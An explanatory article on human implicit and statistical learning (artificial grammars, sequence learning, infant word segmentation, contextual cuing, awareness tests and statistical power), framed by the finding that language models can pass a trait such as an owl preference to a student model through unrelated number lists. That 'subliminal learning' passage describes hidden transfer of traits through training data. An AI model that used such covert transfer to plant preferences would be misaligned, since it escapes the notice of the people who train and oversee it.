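# Human implicit learning and unintended trait absorption in neural networks

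## What counts as learning without explicit cues?

Implicit learning is learning a regularity without intending to and, on the strong definition, without being aware of what one has learned. The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term in 1967, and laboratory work on it grew rapidly from the end of the 1980s. The usual human example is a small child's grammar. As the survey *Unconscious knowledge* points out, a fluent four-year-old puts words in an acceptable order but cannot state the rules for doing so, and most adults do little better.

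A newer example comes from neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. A language model that prefers owls can write lists of numbers that never mention an animal. When developers train a second model on those lists, it may pick up that preference and name the owl as its favourite animal unusually often.

The owl case is an instance of trait absorption, in which a learner acquires a preference, attitude or disposition that its experience or training data do not state and its trainers did not intend. People may do this too, as when a child takes on a parent's dislike of a neighbour that the parent never voiced. Psychologists have had trouble defining precisely what it means to learn something that nobody spelled out. Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer (1998), in *Implicit learning*, mention a review that lists eleven definitions of implicit learning alone. Much of the disagreement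 comes from differing views of what is missing when someone learns "without explicit cues".

### Intention, stimulus, regularity, influence

Psychologists use the term incidental learning for learning that happens unintentionally while a person is doing something else. According to Perruchet's *Implicit Learning* (2008), virtually every definition of implicit learning includes this condition, and some authors require nothing else. Incidental learning can happen with or without awareness of what was learned. For example, a commuter who never set out to memorise the stations on the line may still be able to recite them.

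A person may instead be unaware of the stimulus itself. A subliminal stimulus is too brief or too well masked to perceive consciously. A mask is a pattern that appears just before or after the stimulus and hides it. The practical criterion in *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) is that the person cannot report having perceived the relevant content when asked. The paper excludes cases where people see a stimulus clearly but don't notice how it affects them.

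Implicit learning research mostly studies learners who see or hear every item but are unaware of the pattern that connects them. It overlaps heavily with research on statistical learning, which is learning how often things occur together or follow one another. Conway (2020), in *How does the brain learn environmental structure?*, treats the two as closely related forms of incidental pattern learning. He also warns against reading too much into the word "statistical", because a learner who remembers frequent clusters of items could behave much like one who calculates probabilities.

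Lastly, people can be unaware of an influence on their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot tell which stimulus affected their response, even when they noticed the stimulus. On their account, people explain a choice by picking a plausible cause, not by observing the actual one, and they are right when the two happen to match. They borrow an example from George Miller to show how little of a mental process reaches consciousness. People asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can only reply that it just came to them.

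These kinds of unawareness come apart in ordinary cases.

| Case | Intention to learn | Awareness of the stimulus | Awareness of the regularity | Awareness of the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child learning grammar | No | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |
| Person who likes a brand after pleasant adverts | Usually no | Yes | Varies between people | Varies between people |
| Word flashed for 20 milliseconds | No | No, if the mask works | No regularity to learn | No, if the mask works |
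| Model fine-tuned on number lists | No agreed test | No agreed test, though every digit enters the network | No agreed test | No agreed test |

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, call language the paradigm case of implicit learning. The child hears the sentences, so the learning is not subliminal, but the child has no intention of learning grammar and no statement of its rules.

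The brand example illustrates evaluative conditioning, a change in how much someone likes a thing because it was paired with something they already like or dislike. The viewer sees both the brand and the sunny beach but may not know that the two went together. Knowing which neutral item was paired with which pleasant or unpleasant one is called contingency awareness. A viewer could have this knowledge and still sincerely deny that the beach had anything to do with buying the product.

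Flashing a word for twenty milliseconds is a method from research on masked priming, in which people respond faster or more accurately to a target after a related stimulus that a mask has hidden. Whether viewers can see a word shown that briefly depends on the mask and on the viewer, so researchers have to test for it. It is also doubtful that people learn anything from the word. Shanks and St. John exclude most such effects because they may last only a fraction of a second, whereas learning should last at least seconds or minutes. Social priming is the broader claim that an incidental cue, visible or not, affects later judgements or behaviour. In many social priming studies, participants read the cue in plain view, so the only question is whether they are aware of its influence, as Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014) stress in *On the other side of the mirror*.

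The model fits the table badly because the human columns concern the learner's state of mind, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a language model intends or is aware of anything. They can check that the number lists carry no meaning related to owls, and they can say what they themselves intended, but these are facts about the data and the trainers. When a model acquires another model's trait from outputs unrelated in meaning to that trait, researchers call it subliminal learning. It is not subliminal in the human sense, because no mask hides the numbers and the network processes all of them.

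### Performance measures and awareness measures

An experimenter needs two tests to show that people learned something they are not aware of. A performance measure tests whether they learned it, and an awareness measure tests whether they can recognise or report it. In the usual design, as Cleeremans and colleagues describe it, participants encounter rule-governed material while busy with another task, and then take both tests.

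Suppose people memorise strings of letters without knowing that the strings follow a set of rules. The experimenter then tells them that rules exist and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. Guessing would give 50% correct. If participants reliably do better than that but fail the awareness measure, the experimenter has found a dissociation and concludes that they have knowledge they are unaware of.

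Masked priming experiments apply the same reasoning to a single hidden stimulus. In one standard version, which Stockart and colleagues use as their illustration, a digit flashes up behind a mask and a second, visible digit follows. Participants press a key to show whether the visible digit is larger or smaller than five. The performance measure is how much the hidden digit speeds or slows that response. For the awareness measure, participants have to say whether the *hidden* digit was larger or smaller than five. This is an objective measure, because each answer is right or wrong. A subjective measure has participants rate how clearly they saw the digit, and it runs into a difficulty: given the same faint glimpse, a cautious person reports nothing and a bolder one reports a digit. Researchers therefore often calculate a score called d′ ("d prime"), which separates the ability to tell stimuli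 apart from the willingness to say "yes". (It is a different quantity from the effect size d below.)

The awareness measure is the weak half of the argument. Doyen and colleagues set out four requirements for it. It should be taken at the same time as the performance measure, or people may have forgotten what they knew. It should test the knowledge that drove performance. Someone who sorted letter strings by remembering common letter pairs, for example, will fail a question about rules while being fully aware of the pairs. It should be at least as sensitive as the performance measure. And it should not reward people for saying what they think the experimenter wants to hear. Researchers have long disagreed about whether any existing test meets all four requirements.

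The argument also has a statistical problem, because it depends on awareness being absent, and a small experiment can easily miss awareness that is present.

### Effect sizes and replications

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives a toy dataset in which ten imaginary people respond to words that follow either a related word ("girl" before "boy") or an unrelated one ("card" before "boy"). They take 649 milliseconds on average after a related word and 666 after an unrelated one, a difference of 17 milliseconds. One person is 50 milliseconds faster after a related word and another is 13 milliseconds slower. The standard deviation of the ten differences, a measure of their spread, is 17.7 milliseconds.

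The effect size d is the difference between two conditions in units of standard deviation. Here it is 17 divided by 17.7, or 0.96, which is very large for psychology. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the response times themselves, about 55 milliseconds, gives a d of only 0.31. Both figures are called d, so comparing effect sizes between studies requires knowing which standard deviation the researchers used.

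The 95% confidence interval for the 17-millisecond gain, a measure of the estimate's precision, runs from roughly 4 to 30 milliseconds. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average gain. Because this interval excludes zero, the result is "statistically significant" at the usual 5% level, meaning that if there were no real effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time.

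Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Brysbaert suggests d = 0.4 as a sensible first guess at the smallest effect worth looking for. A study of ten people who each take part in both conditions has about 24% power to detect such an effect. Reaching the conventional 80% takes 52 people, or two groups of 100 if each person takes part in only one condition. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence of no effect. To argue for absence, researchers must show that the effect falls inside a narrow band around zero. For a band from −0.2 to 0.2, Brysbaert puts the number needed at 215 people, each tested in both conditions, so an awareness test on twenty volunteers is far too small to show that they were unaware.

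Low power does more harm when journals favor significant results. *Publication Bias in Psychology* defines publication bias as the tendency for significant results to be published more often, sooner and in more prominent journals. Brysbaert considers a line of research in which every study tests twenty people in both conditions. Only effects above d = 0.47 reach significance, so if journals print only significant results, every published effect will exceed 0.47, whatever the true effect size. Researchers can add to the bias by trying several analyses and reporting the one that gave a significant result, a practice known as p-hacking.

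Preregistration is a remedy for this. Researchers write a time-stamped plan before they collect or examine the data, and usually file it in a public registry. They may still depart from the plan, but *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* notes that readers can spot any changes by comparing the plan with the paper.

A close replication, often called a direct replication, repeats a study using a method as near as possible to the original. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by different means. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* explains that close replications identify findings that were flukes, while conceptual ones show how far a finding generalises. When a conceptual replication fails, defenders of the original study can always blame the change of method. A failed close replication is harder to dismiss,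 provided it has enough participants.

### How a network learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training improves those probabilities.

Given "the cat sat on the", the model might assign "mat" a probability of 0.25 as the next word. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "mat", the loss is 1.39. It would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at a probability of 1.

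The training program then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The full set of these slopes is the gradient. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a weight of 0.80, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.78. Real training averages the slopes over many pieces of text and repeats the step an enormous number of times. No one needs to supply a rule of grammar. The weights come to reflect grammatical regularities because this lowers the loss. The model uses the same set of weights for everything, so a step that makes one string of digits more probable can also shift the probabilities of unrelated sentences.

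This first, long round of training produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as several thousand model answers to customers' questions. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities or only from text the teacher generated. Training only on the text follows the same steps as ordinary next-token training.

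Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes an original matrix W, which is a large table of weights, and trains a small add-on, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while an add-on of rank 8 has 65,536. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more weights.

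All of these methods change a model's weights or add new ones, and the change persists into every later conversation. A prompt leaves the weights as they were. When a user types "you love owls", the words alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and the effect disappears when the instruction is deleted and a new conversation begins. Researchers can also change activations directly by adding a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations that shifts the model's behaviour for as long as they keep adding it. In a single experiment, a developer may give a teacher model a liking for owls with only a prompt, but a student that picks up the liking by training on numbers the teacher generated carries it in its weights and will show it without any prompt about owls.

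## What patterns do people learn without being told to look?

Most of what psychologists know about incidental pattern learning comes from three laboratory tasks. People memorise strings of letters or follow a target around a screen, and infants listen to a voice reciting syllables. The material follows a pattern that the experimenter doesn't mention. A later test shows whether the pattern has affected what people do, but it is harder to determine whether they know what they have learned.

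### Artificial grammars

Arthur Reber introduced artificial grammar learning in 1967. The "grammar" is a small diagram of points and arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Anyone who follows the arrows from the entrance to the exit, writing down the letters on the way, produces a grammatical string. Here is an invented example:

- At the entrance, write M and go to point 1, or write V and go to point 2.
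- At point 1, write T and stay there, or write X and go to point 2.
- At point 2, write R and leave.

This grammar produces VR, MXR, MTXR, MTTXR and so on without end. It cannot produce MXTR, because T is not an option at point 2. The grammars in real experiments are larger. Lavrova and Scolari (2025) used two in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars*. The simpler one has 21 rules and allows ZDPTJ but not ZDTPJ.

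Participants memorise a set of grammatical strings, learn only afterwards that the strings followed rules, and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They typically get about 65% right.

Random guessing should give 50%, but untrained people do not guess at random. In the two experiments of *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, untrained groups' choices depended on features of the strings unrelated to the grammar. A reanalysis of earlier studies found similar biases. Subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's to correct for these biases would give the wrong answer, because the trained participants in the paper's experiments did not share them. Groups trained on randomised strings were less biased and make a better comparison.

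People learn something about a grammar even when they only retype its strings. Lavrova and Scolari told 64 students that they would see messages in an alien language and had them retype 50 strings without memorising them. On a surprise test, the students judged 54% of new strings correctly, whether the grammar was simple or complex. They did better than chance at accepting grammatical strings but not at rejecting ungrammatical ones.

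### The serial reaction time task

Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer published the serial reaction time task in 1987. An asterisk appears in one of four places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching button. Half a second later, the asterisk appears somewhere else. For one group of participants, the order was random. For another, it followed a ten-position sequence, 4-2-3-1-3-2-4-3-2-1, repeated ten times in each of eight blocks. The group with the repeating sequence responded faster and more accurately than the random group (Schwarb and Schumacher, 2012, *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*).

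That result does not show that people learned the cycle, because they could have become faster just by picking up simple frequencies. Locations 2 and 3 each come up three times in every ten steps, and locations 1 and 4 only twice, so keeping a finger ready over 2 or 3 helps. After location 3, the asterisk goes to location 2 two times out of three, and knowing that helps too.

In 1994 Reed and Johnson addressed this problem with sequences in which the next location depends on the previous two. One such sequence is 1-2-1-3-4-2-3-1-4-3-2-4, repeated. Each location appears three times, and each of the other three locations follows it exactly once. Someone who knows only the asterisk's current location therefore has a one-in-three chance of guessing the next one, but the last two locations determine it completely. For example, the asterisk always goes to 1 after 1-2 and to 3 after 4-2. People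 still learned such sequences. Most researchers now train participants on one sequence of this type and then switch to another for a single block. The simple frequencies are the same in both, so if people slow down, they have learned something about the order.

People could be learning where the asterisk goes, or just which finger to move next. Cohen and colleagues trained participants to respond with four fingers, then had them switch to using only the index finger. The sequence learning carried over in full, so it could not have been tied to particular fingers. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, people who only watched the asterisk later showed as much learning as people who had pressed buttons, although Willingham has objected that many participants had worked out the sequence explicitly. Schwarb and Schumacher think people mostly learn links between each stimulus and its response.

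### Finding words in a stream of syllables

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to discover where one word stops and the next begins. One possible clue is transitional probability, the probability that a particular syllable comes next given the current one:

transitional probability from X to Y = number of times Y follows X ÷ number of times X occurs

Suppose a language has three words, *nabeko*, *tigulo* and *wapide*, and an infant hears this:

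*nabekotigulonabekowapidetigulowapidenabeko*

The stream contains seven words. The syllable *na* occurs three times, and *be* follows it every time. The syllable *ko* also occurs three times, but the last one ends the stream, so only two are followed by another syllable.

| Syllable pair | Where it falls | Calculation | Transitional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| na → be | Inside a word | 3 ÷ 3 | 1.0 |
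| be → ko | Inside a word | 3 ÷ 3 | 1.0 |
| ko → ti | Across a boundary | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.5 |
| ko → wa | Across a boundary | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.5 |

A learner who tracked these numbers could place a word boundary wherever the probability drops.

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can do this. They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as *golabu* and *bidaku*, each repeated 45 times. A monotone voice spoke 270 syllables a minute without pauses or stress. The transitional probability between syllables was 1.0 within words and about 0.33 across word boundaries, since any of the other three words could come next.

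Eight-month-olds cannot press buttons, so the experimenters measured how long they listened. A light blinked beside a loudspeaker that repeated one three-syllable string until the infant looked away for two seconds or had looked for a total of 15 seconds. Infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to strings with the same syllables in a new order. Infants who are very familiar with something tend to prefer something new, so the longer listening time suggests that the new strings sounded unfamiliar.

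The infants might have listened longer only because they noticed syllable pairs they had never heard. A second experiment, with another 24 infants, therefore used "part-words", which had occurred in the stream but spanned the boundary between two words. For example, *pigola* came from the end of *daropi* and the start of *golatu*. Infants again listened longer to the less word-like strings, for 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 for words. The published statistics imply an effect size d (the mean difference in listening time divided by the standard deviation of the differences) of just under 0.5 in each experiment.

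Infants had also heard the words about three times as often as the part-words. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, removed this difference by playing two of the words twice as often as the other two. A part-word that straddled the two common words then occurred as often as one of the rarer words, and only the transitional probabilities differed. Infants could still tell the words from the part-words. Learners can also use plain frequency, according to Aslin and Saffran (2025) in *Statistical learning*. Researchers have since found similar learning with musical tones, sequences of shapes and the arrangement of objects in a scene.

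### Rules, fragments or predictions?

Reber believed that his participants unconsciously abstracted the rules of the grammar. On this view, someone who has memorised enough strings has learned something equivalent to the diagram.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, offered a simpler explanation, that people may just remember pairs of adjacent letters. The only pairs that occur in the invented grammar above are MX, MT, TT, TX, XR and VR. The ungrammatical string MXTR contains XT and TR, so a person who has never thought about rules can reject it because those pairs look wrong.

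In the first experiment, some participants studied whole strings and others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups then judged new strings equally well. The second experiment included ungrammatical strings built from legal pairs in illegal places, as TXR would be in the invented grammar, and people found these harder to reject than strings with an illegal pair. Someone who had learned the diagram should reject TXR easily, because no string can start with T. In the third experiment, participants' ability to recognise the pairs was enough to account for their scores on the grammaticality test.

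Other researchers responded by constructing test strings that varied independently in how familiar their fragments were and whether they followed the rules. Knowlton and Squire (1996) found that both affected people's judgements, which suggests that people learn more than fragments. But Lavrova and Scolari point out that making test strings less similar to the training strings can introduce conspicuous oddities, such as an illegal first letter or doubled letter, and people may reject the strings because of these. An effect that looks like knowledge of rules could therefore come from a few easily noticed features.

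Fragments can also explain how infants find words. A listener might break the stream of speech into small pieces more or less at random and remember each piece briefly. Pieces that lie inside a word recur often and grow stronger in memory, while pieces that straddle a boundary recur less often and fade. After a few minutes the listener is left mostly with words, without having calculated any probabilities. Alongside the fragment account, Conway lists the possibility that people remember whole strings and accept a new one if it resembles one in memory, as MTTTXR resembles MTTXR.

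A third type of account is based on prediction. Its best-known version is the simple recurrent network, a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it takes in the current item and a copy of its own internal activity from the previous step, then outputs probabilities for the next item. Because each copy depends partly on the one before it, the network can use information from several steps back. It learns by small gradient steps, much as a language model does.

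After training on the invented grammar, such a network would divide nearly all its probability between T and X after an M, leaving almost none for V or R. Its accuracy in predicting each letter can therefore serve as a judgement of the string. The same mechanism covers the other two tasks. People should respond faster when the asterisk appears where they expect it, and predictions in a stream of syllables should be good within words and poor at the boundaries. The network contains no explicit rules or list of fragments, though with simple material its behaviour is hard to tell from that of someone who remembers fragments.

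All these accounts predict roughly the same thing when the test uses the letters from training. Psychologists have therefore relied heavily on transfer tests, which keep the grammar but change the letters, so that MTTXR might become BKKFD. Participants have never seen the pair BK, so remembering pairs from training doesn't help. A simple recurrent network has trouble too, because training never adjusted the connections from the inputs that stand for the new letters. But a person who had learned abstract rules should still be able to apply them.

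People do show some transfer, although they usually score lower than with the original letters. Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants can do something similar. After listening to three-syllable sequences with one repetition pattern, such as "ga ti ga", the infants could tell that pattern from another when all the syllables were new. Perruchet and Pacteau, who criticized the rule account, argued in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* (1991) that knowledge of pairs and triples explains the standard results, but they accepted that transfer may involve some genuine abstraction.

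Successful transfer to strings in new letters does not prove that people learned abstract rules during training. A computer program that stores only the letter pairs and triples from training can do considerably better than people on transfer tests. Given a string in new letters, it searches for a consistent way of swapping them for old ones that produces familiar fragments. For example, it accepts BKKFD because the letters can be swapped to give MTTXR. The program compares patterns only during the test and learns no rules during training.

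Lavrova and Scolari add that human transfer seems to be limited to simple, obvious features such as repeated letters near the beginning or end of a string. For example, MTTXR and BKKFD both have a double letter in second and third place. Noticing this is a form of abstraction, and it might be all that the infants needed with "ga ti ga", but it is much less than knowing a grammar. The evidence fits the idea that people remember fragments and are sensitive to patterns of repetition, but gives little support to the idea that they learn the full set of rules.

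Aslin and Saffran report that infants, older children and adults tend to generalise a pattern narrowly after only a few examples and broadly after many different ones.

### Attention and other limits

Nissen and Bullemer also tested whether people learn the sequence while doing a second task. In their second experiment, a high or low tone sounded each time the asterisk appeared, and some participants counted the low tones while pressing the buttons. Among those who counted, people who saw the repeating cycle were no faster than people who saw random locations. Nissen and Bullemer concluded that sequence learning requires attention.

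Whether people could learn a sequence while counting tones depended on the sequence. After failing to replicate the original experiment, Cohen and colleagues compared three types. With no tones to count, people learned all three. While counting tones, they could still learn 1-4-3-5-2, in which each location always leads to the same next one, and 1-2-3-2-4-3, in which only some locations do. They could not learn 2-1-3-2-3-1, in which each location leads equally often to either of the other two, so a learner must remember the last two locations to predict the next.

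The tone-counting result may reflect timing rather than attention. *Temporal effects in sequence learning* describes Frensch and Miner's suggestion that counting lengthens the pause between a response and the next asterisk. With more time between them, successive locations are less likely to be in memory together, so people are less likely to connect them. If so, a longer pause without counting should impair learning similarly.

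Experiments with two streams of items avoid the timing problem because the attended and ignored items arrive at the same pace. In 2005 Turk-Browne, Jungé and Scholl showed people a sequence that mixed shapes of two colours. Within each colour, the shapes came in fixed groups of three. Participants watched for immediate repeats in one colour and ignored the other. Afterwards they could recognise the groups in the attended colour but not those in the ignored one. They had not been told to look for groups in either colour, so learning here needed attention to the items but no intention to find the pattern.

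Conway describes experiments in which participants learned separate patterns from two streams at once, provided that the streams differed in kind, such as shapes and colours or tones and spoken nonsense words. The findings could be reconciled if attention can cover two streams when a person has no reason to ignore one. Aslin and Saffran think that statistical learning may happen without overt attention but that attention clearly speeds it up.

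Conway proposes that people learn patterns through two mechanisms. One automatically picks up links between neighbouring items of the same kind. The other depends on attention and working memory, and people need it for patterns that span a gap. For example, an English speaker who hears "is" expects an "-ing" a word or two later. This would explain why Cohen's participants could learn the simple sequences while counting tones but not the one that required two steps of context.

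Learning also depends on the sense involved. Adults learn sequences of sounds better than matching visual ones, and they learn sounds best at a fast pace and visual items best at a slow pace. In one study that Conway co-wrote, adults learned sequences within a single sense but failed to learn when an item in one sense predicted the next item in another, such as a picture that predicted a sound.

### How reliable is the evidence?

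The evidence for the infant result is weaker than its fame suggests. *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation* (Black and Bergmann, 2017) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. It found a small but significant effect in studies modelled on the 1996 experiment, but no significant effect across all studies in which infants could use transitional probabilities to find words. However, real effects can cancel out when listening times are averaged, because infants who know the words well tend to listen longer to new strings, while infants who are still learning may prefer familiar ones.

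Some recent experiments with adults have found no learning. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (Jenkins, Leung and colleagues, 2024) combined an artificial grammar with a reaction time task, following an earlier design that had worked. Six nonsense words appeared on a screen in three columns. A voice spoke one word from each column in turn, and participants clicked on it as fast as they could. The first word always predicted the third, so a sequence starting with *bek* ended with *jat*, whichever of 24 words came between them. After 432 such sequences, the experimenters switched to endings that broke the pattern. People who had learned the pattern should have responded faster and faster to the third word, then slowed down when the ending was wrong.

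The 28 participants in the first experiment did not get faster at the predictable word relative to the first one, and the slowing on wrong endings fell just short of significance. A second experiment, with 38 people, replaced the nonsense words with familiar plants, animals and foods. Responses to the final item sped up over the session, but wrong endings did not reliably slow them, so it is doubtful that the speed-up came from learning the pairs. In a third experiment, 32 people saw abstract shapes, and for about half of them the predictive shape came immediately before the one it predicted. They showed no learning.

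Participants also judged whether sequences followed the grammar, and as a group they were at chance in all three experiments. It is therefore unlikely that they had learned the grammar and that reaction times were just too crude to reveal it. A more likely explanation, which Jenkins and colleagues favour, is that clicking interfered with learning. People dealt with each item separately and had no period of simply watching or listening in which to take in the whole sequence.

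All three experiments also had fewer than the 52 people that, by Brysbaert's figures, such a design needs. But averages can make learning look more common than it is. In the first experiment, three of the 28 participants showed the expected reaction times and then did very well on the later tests, while almost everyone else showed no sign of learning. Jenkins and colleagues say they would not have believed a significant group average if so few people had produced it.

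Recall and judgements gave different results in a study that tested memory instead of speed. Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, reasoned that people should remember grammatical sequences more easily, because items that often occur together can be stored as one unit. Participants watched sequences of abstract shapes, then tried to reproduce new five-shape sequences by clicking on the shapes in order. Neither the 22 people in the laboratory nor the 43 online recalled grammatical sequences better than ungrammatical ones. But when they later judged whether sequences followed the pattern, both groups did better than chance, with 59% and then 65% correct in the laboratory and 55% and then 58% online.

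Judgements may not be a more sensitive test than recall. Before making them, participants saw the grammatical sequences again and learned that there was a pattern, so some of the learning may have happened after the recall task. The recall task was also less able to detect learning, because most of the transitions in the "ungrammatical" sequences were legal and people could have grouped those just as easily.

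Even a task that reliably shows learning in a group may be a poor measure of individuals. If everyone learns about the same amount, the group average can be reliable while the differences between people are mostly noise. This matters because Jenkins and colleagues hoped eventually to compare people with and without conditions such as dyslexia, which requires each person's score to be similar each time they are tested. In the recall study, participants made grammaticality judgements in two runs of 16. The correlation between participants' scores on the two runs, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, was 0.26 in the laboratory and 0.43 online.

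With only sixteen judgements, the scores of people who guess every time will average 50% with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, which is about as large as the learning effect itself. Combining the two runs would raise reliability to about 0.41 for the laboratory group and 0.60 for the online group, according to the standard formula for the reliability of a longer test, but both values are still low for comparing one person with another.

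Reaction time tasks have a related problem. In the first of the three clicking experiments, people's response times were very consistent, with reliabilities above 0.9. But learning is measured by subtracting one response time from another, which removes much of the stable difference between people in how fast they generally click.

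## Do people know what they have learned?

On the strong definition, learning is implicit only if people are not aware of what they learned. Being unable to put it into words is not enough, because they may still recognise it. In 1994 Shanks and St. John formalised two requirements for a measure of awareness. The Information Criterion requires it to test the same knowledge that improved performance, and the Sensitivity Criterion requires it to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Since it is hard to prove that a test detects everything, they would also accept an awareness test that differs from the performance test only in its instructions.

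They applied both conditions to a well-known experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987). Participants pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's location on the seventh depended on where it had been on the first, third, fourth and sixth. Over thousands of sets, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. Nobody could state a rule or even say which four trials mattered.

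But people did not need the full rule to get faster. If the target was in quarter A on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on the seventh as in B or C. Lewicki and colleagues asked participants for complete sequences, so someone who had noticed only this pattern would not have counted as aware. The experiment therefore fails the Information Criterion. It probably fails the Sensitivity Criterion too, because participants had the screen, the keyboard and the rhythm of the trials to prompt them during the task but not during the interview.

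Asking people what they know while they are still learning creates a different problem, because the questions can draw their attention to what they are learning. In one conditioning study, participants seemed aware of 18% of the pairings when the experimenters asked only at the end, and of 77% when the experimenters also asked during learning. Most researchers therefore test awareness afterwards and infer what people knew earlier.

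### Contextual cuing

Much of the recent argument concerns a task that Chun and Jiang introduced in 1998. Participants look for a T lying on its side among several Ls and press a key to show which way it points. Some arrangements of letters repeat, with the T in the same place, while others are new each time. Participants are not told this, but they come to find the T faster in the repeated displays, an effect called contextual cuing. Afterwards they usually take a recognition test, where they say whether they have seen each display before. Smyth and Shanks suggest in *Awareness in contextual cuing* (2008) that the task appeals to researchers because visual search seems to happen outside awareness and conscious control.

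Zang, Zinchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing*, provide a typical example. In their first experiment, 28 people searched 30 blocks of displays, each with 12 repeated and 12 new arrangements. They were 194 milliseconds faster on the repeated ones overall, though not in the first block, before anything had repeated. On the recognition test, they said they had seen 57% of the repeated displays and 54% of the new ones, not a significant difference. In a second experiment, with 20 repeated and 4 new displays per block, the figures were 62% and 48%, a significant difference. The first experiment alone could have been taken as evidence of unconscious learning, but its recognition test had only 24 trials, so Zang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from it.

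*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, which contained 181 statistical analyses of awareness tests. Of those analyses, 78.5% were nonsignificant. Researchers had usually taken such results to mean that participants were unaware of what they had learned.

Many nonsignificant results together are not evidence of no effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a hundred people each toss it twenty times, only about 13 of them will get enough heads for a significant result. The other 87 might report that the coin seems fair. But the hundred people together will have about 1,200 heads in 2,000 tosses, which a fair coin would practically never produce.

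If participants had known nothing, about 5% of the awareness tests should have been significant by chance, and about half of the scores should have been above chance. Instead, 21.5% of the tests were significant, and two thirds of the scores were above chance. Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size for 96 of the tests, and the combined estimate was d = 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). When they removed every test that was significant by itself, the estimate fell to 0.16 but was still reliably above zero.

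The median sample was 16 people. If the true effect is 0.31, a study of that size has about a 21% chance of a significant result, which is almost exactly the proportion of significant results that Vadillo and colleagues found. A study would need 84 people to have an 80% chance.

Vadillo and colleagues found that awareness tests with more trials were more likely to be significant. In one experiment by Smyth and Shanks, a test that was nonsignificant after 24 trials became significant after 96. Publication bias could also produce too many significant results, but it should do so mostly in small, noisy tests, where large effects turn up by luck. And researchers may have had a reason to prefer null results, since papers with words such as "implicit" or "unconscious" in their titles tended to appear in more prestigious journals.

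The estimate of 0.31 may be somewhat too high, because researchers with nonsignificant results often left out the statistics needed to calculate effect sizes. It also does not establish Vadillo and colleagues' conclusion that the learning was conscious. An above-chance average means that some people recognised some displays, but not that recognising them made the search faster. Vadillo and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Most favoured no awareness, though never strongly, while some of the others strongly favoured awareness. Vadillo and colleagues see this as some encouragement for the idea that contextual cuing can be unconscious.

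Defenders of unconscious learning can also point out that the effect on search times is usually larger than d = 1, which seems too large for such weak recognition to explain. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, answer with an example about babies. Newborn boys and girls differ in average weight by about 100 grams, which is easy to detect by weighing hundreds of babies. But the weights within each sex have a standard deviation of about 400 grams, so someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time. The same information therefore reveals a clear average difference but allows only poor guesses about individual babies. Likewise, the effect on search times is measured over hundreds of trials, while each recognition judgement is about a single display.

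To compare participants' search times fairly with their recognition, Meyen and colleagues calculated how well someone could tell repeated displays from new ones using the search times alone. They reanalysed 20 studies with 56 experiments or conditions. In 19 of the studies, no condition showed a significant advantage for search times over recognition. The other study had four conditions with an advantage, but people in those conditions were faster on the repeated set even in the first block, before any display had repeated, so that set may just have been easier.

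Meyen and colleagues made several choices that favoured finding an advantage, which makes its absence more convincing. But their Bayes factors gave evidence against an advantage in only 28 of the 56 cases and were inconclusive in 24. The reanalysis removes most of the evidence that search times reflect additional, unconscious knowledge, but it does not prove that no such knowledge exists.

### Selecting people who seem unaware

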